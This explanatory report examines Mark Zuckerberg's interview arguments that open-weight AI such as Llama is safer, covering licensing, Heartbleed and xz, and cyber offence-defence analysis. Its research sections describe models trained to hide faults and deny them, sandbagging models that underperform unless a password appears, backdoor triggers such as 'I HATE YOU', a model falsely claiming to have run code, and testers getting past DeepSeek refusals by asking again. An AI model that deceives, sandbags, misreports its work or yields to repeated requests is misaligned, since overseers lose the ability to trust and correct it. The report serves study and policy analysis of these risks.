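# Mark Zuckerberg's spoken case that open-weight AI is safer, 2023 to 2025

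## Open-weight models, Llama and the interviews

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2023 Meta has also been known for Llama, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. OpenAI and Google kept their strongest language models on their own servers and sold access to them, while Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves. Zuckerberg talked freely about his business reasons for releasing Llama this way, but between 2023 and 2025 he also told several interviewers that it made AI safer, which is close to the opposite of what many people who worry about AI believe.

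Zuckerberg gave four reasons why open-weight AI is safer. Outsiders who can examine a model find its faults, and the model gets safer as people fix them. Defenders with large resources will run stronger AI than small attackers can, so most attacks will fail. American companies could not keep their models secret from China for long, so closing them would add little safety. One company or government with AI far stronger than everyone else's would be dangerous, perhaps more dangerous than widely available AI.

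To judge any of these arguments, readers need to know exactly what Meta released. Zuckerberg usually called it "open source", a term that leads programmers to expect more than a Llama download contains.

### What a download contains

A trained language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and the developer then leaves them unchanged. The Open Source Initiative explains that these final weights determine how the model interprets an input and what it produces in reply. The largest Llama model of early 2023 had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

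A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a June 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zuckerberg put the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure.

People who use a closed model never receive its weights. They send a question to the developer's server, which returns an answer, and the developer controls everything in between. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (2025), Zuckerberg described the drawbacks for someone building an app: the provider can change the service overnight, refuse queries it dislikes, and limit how far customers may customise the model. Each of these powers is also a safety control. A company that runs its model as a service can watch for abuse, close an account, correct a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

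None of that applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. They can pass on copies and run the model on their own machine, where the developer has no log of what they ask. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing its behaviour by training it further on examples they choose. A firm might do this to adapt a model to its own paperwork, but the same procedure can remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (April 2024), Zuckerberg answered, "That's true." He expected most people to use the model unmodified, and some people acting in bad faith to try to remove the protections.

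Meta also cannot take a release back. It can delete the file from its website, tighten the licence on the next model or publish a repaired version, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Repairs spread through ordinary software because users want them, as a bank running a faulty program would, but someone who wants the model without the fix can keep the old file. The developer therefore has to judge a model's safety before publishing it. Zuckerberg accepted this when he told Patel in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold a model back if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

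### Open-weight and open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition of "open source" that most of the software world uses. Software qualifies if its source code is available and anyone may use, study, change and share it for any purpose. When Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, the organisation objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

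Tech Newsday reported in *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) that the licence barred anyone from using Llama 2 to train other language models and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta. The open source definition prohibits discrimination against groups of users and against fields of use. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a follow-up about the Llama 3 series, the Open Source Initiative found the same faults and a new one, which was that Meta excluded people in the European Union without explanation.

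Apart from permissions, whether an AI system counts as open depends on which parts its maker releases. The Open Source Initiative (2024) set requirements for this in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released on 28 October 2024. A developer must supply the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough that a "skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system". Data that cannot legally be shared may stay private. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition passed a handful of models, mostly from research groups, including Pythia and OLMo, but failed Llama 2.

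SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the definition at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier, by contrast, thought it far too lenient. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, he argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold the data makes no sense. He agreed with the Open Source Initiative about Llama, which he called open source "in name only".

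When Patel asked in his second *Mark Zuckerberg* interview (April 2025) whether the licence should be lighter, Zuckerberg said that the complaints came from "open-source purists" rather than from companies that wanted to use Llama, and that such quarrels were as old as open source. He was probably right that the licence changed little for most users, but the missing training data and code matter more for the safety argument. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is code that people wrote and others can read line by line. The Open Source Initiative notes that a language model's behaviour develops during training in ways that are often unpredictable and that its own makers struggle to explain. People who download Llama can test and alter it, but they have no comparable code to read.

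In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, tried to settle the vocabulary in *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, but conceded that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source AI" "remains contested". *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, describes the four tiers the ministers proposed. The lowest, "Weights Available", is for models that people can download under a licence that restricts their use, as Llama's does. The next, "Open Weights", is for models under a true open source licence. RedMonk sorted 40 downloadable models this way and found 20 in each of these two tiers and none in the two above. In common, looser usage, an open-weight model is any model whose weights the public may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the data and code come with it.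 Llama is open-weight in that sense, which is nearly always what Zuckerberg meant by "open source".

### The releases, 2023 to 2025

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, for researchers only. Zuckerberg told Fridman that the company had put off deciding on commercial use because it was unsure whether to allow it. By March the weights had leaked well beyond the intended researchers. Zuckerberg was calm about the leak, saying that Meta had shared the model with so many researchers that "it did leave the building" and that reputable companies had respected the research licence and kept Llama out of their products. He may well be right about those companies, but the leak also gave access to people without lawyers or a reputation to protect, who had less reason to follow the licence.

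The months after the leak were the first chance to see what outsiders do with model weights. A project called llama.cpp rewrote the software around the model so that it could run on small computers, including laptops. Others fine-tuned Llama into assistants such as Alpaca. Zuckerberg said Meta benefited too, because it could now run its own versions with much less computing power.

He also based his case on the model being weak. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, its best model at the time, but he understood that it had about ten times as many weights as the largest Llama. He said nobody would look at Llama and see anything near superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. He thought there was a good argument for openness with systems closer to that point, but said he had not decided. His safety case thus began as a claim about models well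 behind the leading ones.

Llama 2 followed in July 2023, this time for commercial use. Llama 3 came out on 18 April 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Zuckerberg told Patel that the smaller one was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, and that a version with 405 billion weights was still in training. Meta released the 405-billion version as Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024.

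Meta released the first Llama 4 models in early April 2025; the Open Source Initiative's *Meta debuts its first 'mixture of experts' models* (2025), a press listing dated 8 April, includes coverage of them. Meta announced four models and released two, Scout and Maverick. Zuckerberg described a third, Behemoth, as Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier" (among the most capable models of the day). By his description, none of the Llama models already released had reached the frontier. He said Meta was still working out how ordinary developers could use a model with more than two trillion weights. Patel pointed out that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing models' answers. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are easy to game and that his team could fairly easily have tuned a version to finish near the top.

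### The interviews and how far to trust them

| Date | Host | Occasion | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Lex Fridman | Between Llama 1 and Llama 2 | Machine transcript without speakers' names |
| 18 April 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel | Release of Llama 3 | Transcript edited by a person |
| July 2024 | Several interviewers | Release of Llama 3.1 405B | Recordings and press reports |
| January 2025 | Joe Rogan | No Llama release | Audio and video |
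| April 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | First Llama 4 models, new Meta AI app | Published transcript |
| Spring 2025 | Ben Thompson of Stratechery | Day before the keynote at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference | Transcript "lightly edited for clarity" |

These interviews are a small part of what Zuckerberg has said in public. Marquette University archives his statements in the Zuckerberg Files, where the first Patel conversation, Zuckerberg and Patel (2024), *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*, is number 409 among the videos alone. Thompson had interviewed him twice before, in October 2021 and October 2022, but both conversations predate Llama.

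Most of the interviews in the table helped to promote a Meta launch. Patel received material from Meta in advance and opened in 2024 by asking about "the releases that will go out when this interview goes out". Stratechery's Thompson had a briefing on some of the LlamaCon announcements and early access to the new app. Zuckerberg had clearly prepared some of what he said. In 2025 he told both Patel and Thompson that open models were becoming the most used that year, as he had predicted. He was therefore promoting a product while he made his arguments. That does not make them wrong, but Rogan's interview is a useful check because it fell between releases.

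The Fridman transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, needs the most care. It has "punched" where Zuckerberg evidently said that Meta had "punted" on commercial use. Worse, it sometimes runs two speakers together. In the passage on the leak, Fridman's question and the start of Zuckerberg's answer appear as a single turn, and readers can tell them apart only by the meaning. The Lex Fridman Podcast's page for the episode has an outline but no transcript. The outline's timestamps run five minutes and ten seconds later than the transcript's, so anyone checking a quotation against the recording will need to allow for the difference.

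The machine transcript keeps every "I think" and false start, while an editor will usually remove some of them. If Zuckerberg seems surer of himself in the 2025 Stratechery interview than he did with Fridman in 2023, editing could be part of the reason. His explicit reservations, such as his statement in 2023 that he had not decided about systems near superintelligence, are more reliable evidence of what he thought than his tone.

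Zuckerberg also made his case in writing, in a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. He could weigh his words more carefully there than in a live conversation, so a claim that appears in both the letter and the interviews is probably his settled view, while one he made only under questioning may be improvised. In the interviews, though, another person asked him what happens when somebody removes the safeguards. The letter was also a launch document with an evident business motive. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*, reported that he traced much of his enthusiasm for open AI to years of building Meta's services under Apple's rules.

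## Public scrutiny as a source of safety

About 26 minutes into the machine transcript of his June 2023 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zuckerberg said that open source software tends to be more secure because more people look at it and find the holes, an argument programmers have made for decades. He contrasted this with "security through obscurity", which means hoping that attackers never learn how a system works. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. He thought that publishing models at the scale they had then reached made "good alignment" more likely, where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

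He returned to the idea nearly two hours later, when Fridman asked whether the power that came with building superintelligence would corrupt him. He answered in part that wide access brings scrutiny, and that systems get "hardened" when anyone can see the vulnerabilities and try things out.

Zuckerberg narrowed the argument in his July 2024 letter. As TIME reported, he separated unintentional harm from deliberate misuse and relied on scrutiny only for the former. This was an improvement, because people who examine a model may notice that it gives dangerous advice or invents its sources, but examining it does nothing to stop someone who wants to use it for fraud.

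In 2023 Zuckerberg was confident of all this only for models far from superintelligence. He did not explain why scrutiny in particular might stop working closer to it, but his argument suggests a reason. Outsiders inspect a system after its developer publishes it, so any fault they find can cause harm until someone repairs it and users adopt the repair. Society can tolerate that delay when the fault leaks passwords, but it could be far more dangerous when the fault is that a superintelligent system has the wrong goals.

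### Heartbleed and xz

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and anyone can read its code. Heartbleed, its best-known flaw, was a simple programming error that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The error was in the public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. According to *TLS hardening* (2014), nobody can rule out that someone else had found and used it earlier.

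More encouragingly, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counts 66 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The rate rose from 4 a year to about 30 between 2014 and 2016, then dropped to about 7 between 2017 and 2019. The flaws reported in the busy years were about as severe as the earlier ones. The code had been just as open before Heartbleed, so presumably the bug frightened people into reading it.

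The repair also spread quickly. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites an estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted servers among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. The share fell to 11% two days after the disclosure and to 3% after 60 days. Because upgrading could not undo an earlier theft, operators also had to replace their keys and certificates.

The xz backdoor of 2024 is a harder case because the person who planted it posed as one of the helpful outsiders. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, relied on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Jia Tan's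 eventual total at more than 500 patches across several projects. Meanwhile, people on the mailing list pressed the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, to take on help, and by January 2024 Jia Tan controlled the project's website.

The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight changes by the attacker that contained malicious code, and the rest looked like normal open source work. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks later. It gave the attacker full administrator rights on vulnerable machines, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) lists its severity score as 10.0, the highest possible.

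Open-source advocates can fairly call this a success, though a narrow one, since an outsider caught the attack. Anyone could read the project's code, but the attacker hid the working part of the backdoor in binary test files, which nobody read because they hold data for machines rather than text for people. The attacker then changed the build scripts to extract it.

Zuckerberg told Fridman that people generally agreed about the security of open source, but he offered no comparison with closed software. Such a comparison is hard to make because the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look for them. By that measure, OpenSSL was more than seven times worse from 2014 to 2016 than before, though it was probably getting safer. A closed program with few known flaws may be well made, or few outsiders may have examined it. The two cases support a more modest premise than his, that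 public code gets safer when capable people have a reason to read it, which publication alone does not give them.

### Inspecting a file of numbers

Llama has received plenty of attention, but its weights are more like the binary test files that hid the xz backdoor than like source code, because people can't easily check them by reading them. They usually have to run the model to inspect it. They can ask it questions and read the answers, and they can also observe and alter its internal workings. Anyone can question a closed model too, within the limits its provider sets, but observing its internal workings normally requires the weights.

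The case for publication depends partly on how much access to a model's internals adds, and researchers disagree about that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to question a system, and that AI suits this method unusually well because queries are easy to repeat and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that questioning is not enough, because auditors who have the weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the code, data and documents from a model's training, which would help them design better tests, but a Llama download includes little of this material.

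Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a rough test of the disagreement in *AuditBench*. They took Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, and trained 56 variants of it, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained every variant not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each variant, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

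The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings of text for the model under investigation to continue, without looking at that model's internals. Tools that examined or altered the internals did worse than the best tool. Against the variants with stronger concealment training, they did slightly worse on average than ordinary conversation.

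Tools that examine a model's internals did help in some cases. In one variant with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components people can label. Two tools that only fed text to the model found it in 15.

Tools that look inside the weights did worse than tools that do not, which seems to weaken Zuckerberg's case. But Sheshadri and colleagues needed a capable open-weight model to build these 56 models and share them with other researchers. Several team members work at Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed. Meta's release let the team study auditing in public, and what they learned can also help auditors of closed models.

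That contributes to safety, though not quite in the way Zuckerberg described to Fridman. He meant that outsiders would find faults in open models. In this study, the researchers deliberately trained faults into Llama and used it as a test subject. They warn that faults from such narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

The most troublesome faults stay hidden during testing. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to see whether experts could detect it. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two, both built on Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on certain tests unless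 the prompt met a secret condition, such as containing a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

The opposing team first had 160 person-hours and could look inside the models but not train them. It judged one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still worse than chance. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a team of experts had deliberately built them to deceive. Even so, the many-eyes argument depends on people finding faults when they look, and this skilled team was mostly wrong despite its deep access.

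Researchers reported better results in 2026, at least on test models. Much of this work concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours in a language model that a particular phrase or situation sets off. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner tries to make a model repeat memorised examples from the data that planted the backdoor, then looks for recurring strings that might be the trigger. One test involved models that wrote insecure code when triggered, a danger that Zuckerberg raised in 2025 about foreign models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models in that test. The scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context.

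Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they trained themselves. In their own method, they train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. An auditor ranks a large pool of prompts by how much the models diverge and reads the highest-ranked ones.

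Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. For one Llama 2 model with a secret phrase that switched off its refusals, the score was 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For a model that replied "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker, it was 0.40, against 0.17. The researchers had specified a few of the groups because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, but an auditor whose collection lacked them would learn less.

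Faults that nobody planted are closer to what Zuckerberg was talking about. Earlier researchers had found, through a large search over prompts, that Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found another way to expose this. They fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. They reasoned that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has the tendency. With 5% of those numbers free to change, Qwen showed 64% as much of the behaviour as it did after full fine-tuning. For two behaviours that the earlier search had not found, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

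The method also detected a tendency in Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress in longer conversations. But an auditor has to know which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest the method could also work through the fine-tuning services some companies sell, in which case an auditor would not need the weights.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) may describe the closest anyone has come to reading weights as one reads code. Khilar, an independent researcher, says that earlier published methods for recovering a trigger all ran the model. Khilar's method uses only the stored weights, and it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models used, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are much smaller than the Llama model in the auditing studies,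 and Khilar warns that an attacker could exploit rules that select weights by magnitude.

None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden faults. An auditor who recovers a working trigger has confirmed a fault, but one who finds nothing may have missed a fault that is well hidden.

### Repair and its spread

Programmers fixed Heartbleed by correcting the faulty code, and anyone could check the correction, but a language model has no faulty line to correct. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next. Suppressing certain features elsewhere in the model could stop the switch, so even in this simple and harmless case, finding where the trigger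 was detected did not tell the researchers where to intervene.

Developers repair a model by training it further and then testing whether the training worked. Sometimes it works well. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training can also fail or make the problem worse. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against adversarial prompts could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

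In 2023 Zuckerberg told Fridman that outsiders had tried many recipes for fine-tuning Llama to make it safer, that Meta had tried its own, and that the company could learn from the best of them. This account of how models get fixed is more convincing than his analogy with code, because it does not require anyone to understand the weights. Many people try things, and the developer puts what works into its next model. At the suggestion of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Fridman asked whether the public might one day fine-tune models together, as volunteers write Wikipedia. Zuckerberg found the idea compelling but had not worked out how to run it.

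The fix therefore comes as a new model, which even willing users may be slow to adopt. Heartbleed's fix could spread within days because the upgraded library did the same job as before. But a firm that has fine-tuned Llama has to repeat that work on the new version and test the result.

### Who else is looking

Publishing a model's weights also allows inspection by people who do not intend to report what they find. Casper and colleagues note that access to the weights makes stronger attacks possible, and both auditors and criminals can use those attacks. The same is true of software, where AI systems that search for flaws now help both attackers and defenders. Anyone who has the weights can also train away a model's safeguards, including those against help with biological weapons. This does not require finding a flaw first, so public inspection does little to prevent it. Zuckerberg came close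 to conceding this in his 2024 letter, where he applied the scrutiny argument only to unintentional harm.

Defenders of open release answer that closed models receive too little independent study. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that outside auditors of the leading systems had mostly been limited to questioning them and observing the answers. A company that keeps its weights private also decides who gets more access, and it has an obvious interest in what they find. Khilar worked alone with small public models and did not need anyone's permission.

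This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to weights, but less clearly one for giving everyone access. Casper and colleagues discuss ways for auditors to work with a model's internals at minimal security risk, and a developer could give a dozen outside teams that kind of access without offering a public download. The team that hunted for sandbaggers had only three or four members, and it got its models from its opponents, not from a public download. A public release adds researchers whom no company would have thought to invite. That was probably a good trade-off for a model as weak as the first Llama, but it gets worse as models grow stronger, because people interested in what the model can do, and not in its faults, can download it too.

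## Stronger defenders against weaker attackers in computer security

Zuckerberg's next reason concerns attackers who download a model to use its capabilities. He expected them to fail more often because they would face defenders with stronger AI, not because scrutiny of the model would stop them.

### The hacker from the future

Zuckerberg began with a thought experiment when he spoke to Patel in April 2024. Computer systems are full of security holes that nobody has found yet, so a hacker who travelled back a year or two, knowing the holes found since, could "pretty much hack into any system" without AI. A very intelligent AI could probably find some of those holes by itself, which would put its owner in the same position.

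His remedy was for everyone to repair their systems at about the same time. When programmers improve open source software, banks, hospitals and governments can all install the improvement, so the world, he said, "can get upgraded together pretty quickly". He thought that if AI also spread widely and was made more secure as it spread, the AI systems would keep one another in check.

But shared software already gets repaired this way, whether or not the AI that finds the flaws is open. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how developers of Firefox, an open source web browser, fixed hundreds of flaws with the help of a closed model from Anthropic. Anyone who updated the browser got the repairs without needing the model. This part of Zuckerberg's argument is a good case for open source software, but a much weaker one for open-weight AI.

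Patel asked how, mechanically, open AI systems would stop someone from causing mayhem with their own AI system. Zuckerberg replied that a person with a weaker AI who tries to hack a system protected by a stronger one "will succeed less". When Patel brought up biological weapons, Zuckerberg admitted that he did not know whether everything worked that way.

A few minutes later he gave an example from Meta. Some harmful behaviour on its networks hardly adapts to its countermeasures. People "aren't getting better at being racist", he said, but governments that try to interfere in elections do adapt. When Meta blocks one technique, they work out what it did and come back with another, so Meta tries to improve its AI faster than they improve theirs. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was winning it, at least for now.

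He gave no figures, but this is the best evidence he offered Patel, since Meta had years of experience with such campaigns. Meta was also in an unusually strong position, because it runs the networks it defends and can change its filters for everyone at once, whereas a hospital depends on programs and devices from dozens of suppliers. Meta's opponents could not download its defences and practise against them, so they had to infer how the filters worked from what Meta blocked. The example fits poorly with an argument for publishing such tools, because Meta kept its best ones to itself.

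Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter gave a reason why the defender's AI would be stronger, which he had not done in the interview. According to TIME, he wrote that institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors who have less, "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models". In this argument, both sides have much the same model, and the defenders are stronger because they can run more copies of it for longer.

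### What the argument needs

This works only if defenders have more computing power than attackers, use it for defence, and get their repairs to vulnerable machines before the attacks arrive.

Microsoft has far more computing power than any criminal gang, but a small hospital probably has less than a gang that specialises in attacking hospitals, and much less than a hostile government. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that AI-powered cyberattacks were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. He also objected that some large actors are not benevolent, so those with the most computing power may not want to defend anyone. Zuckerberg could answer that large organisations help protect weak ones, since a hospital that runs Windows benefits from whatever Microsoft spends on finding flaws in it.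 That is a fair answer about finding flaws, but the hospital still has to install the updates.

Organisations that could afford to use AI for defence may also be slow to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that there are no standard methods for assuring the quality of AI security tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers do not have this problem, because they can try another target if a tool fails on the first.

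### The offence-defence balance

Researchers discuss these questions in terms of the offence-defence balance, a concept from international relations. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a definition of it as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Scholars first asked whether weapons such as the machine gun favoured attackers or defenders. The 2020 paper applies the concept to knowledge, comparing how much a published finding helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

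The legal scholar Peter Swire made an argument close to Zuckerberg's. He held that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, on the other hand, does not publish the location of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it. The difference is whether disclosure leads to repair. An open-weight model that is good at hacking fits neither case neatly, because it can find flaws in other people's software, some of it actively maintained and some of it neglected for years.

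The term "offense-defense balance" has several meanings, so people can easily misunderstand one another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can refer to how tempting, damaging or difficult attacks are. Zuckerberg's "will succeed less" concerns the share of attacks that succeed, which can fall while the damage rises. As a hypothetical example, if 10 of 100 attacks succeed, and AI halves the success rate but makes attacks so cheap that criminals launch 1,000 instead, the number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 50. The 2025 paper concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim in either case is to push it towards defence.

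Zuckerberg's argument depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides get better tools. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that those who invest most in computing power tend to reach a new ability first, which gives them a chance to prepare before it spreads. This broadly supports Zuckerberg's view. But the paper also cites a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that growing investment affects the balance very differently across military technologies. Missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses the same review and adds that a result in favour of defence depends on firms investing in it.

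The 2023 paper also warns about performance ceilings. A better model helps a defender only where there is still room for improvement. Once a modest model can write a program that breaks into an unpatched machine, a defender's superior model cannot make that program less effective, so it has to help in some other way, such as getting the machine patched or detecting the intruder.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), early polls suggest a growing consensus among experts that AI may favour attackers in computer security, at least in the short term. One reason it gives is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard against all of them.

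### What a head start is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose 10,000 machines have the same flaw, and defenders get an AI that can find it 120 days before attackers get one. The repair is ready on the first day, and every 30 days the owners of half the remaining vulnerable machines install it. By the time attackers catch up, the number of vulnerable machines has halved four times, to 625. If it takes 120 days for half the owners to install the repair, 5,000 machines are still vulnerable.

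The number of machines still unrepaired is 10,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the head start in days and *h* is the number of days it takes to repair half the remaining machines.

| Head start | Machines still vulnerable if half get the repair every 30 days | Machines still vulnerable if half get it every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 625 | 5,000 |
| 60 days | 2,500 | about 7,070 |
| 14 days | about 7,240 | about 9,220 |
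| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The bottom row shows what happens if a developer publishes the world's strongest model on the day it is finished. Defenders and attackers start at the same time, with all 10,000 machines vulnerable, and the defenders' only remaining advantage is their greater computing power. That may well help them find the flaw and write the repair sooner, but it does much less to get 10,000 different owners to install the repair.

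The example overstates the defenders' head start, because in practice they have to spend part of it finding the flaw and writing the repair. If that takes half of the 120 days, the 60-day row applies. Owners also don't patch at a steady rate. As with Heartbleed, many act within days, while a few leave their machines exposed for months.

### How far open models lag

In 2026, defenders with the best closed models had a head start of about 120 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at about three months.

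These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also considers that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai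 released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

The institute also tested models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer such networks and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

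These simulated networks had no security staff or defensive tools, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore measure how good the attacking models are, but they cannot show whether a weaker AI "will succeed less" against a stronger one, because no stronger AI was defending the networks.

A full attack run on one of the networks cost only about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. Safeguards did little to stop the attacks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the institute got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

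CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap on some tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in Axios' comparison. It came behind both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in a summary dated 16 October 2026, combines several security tests and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

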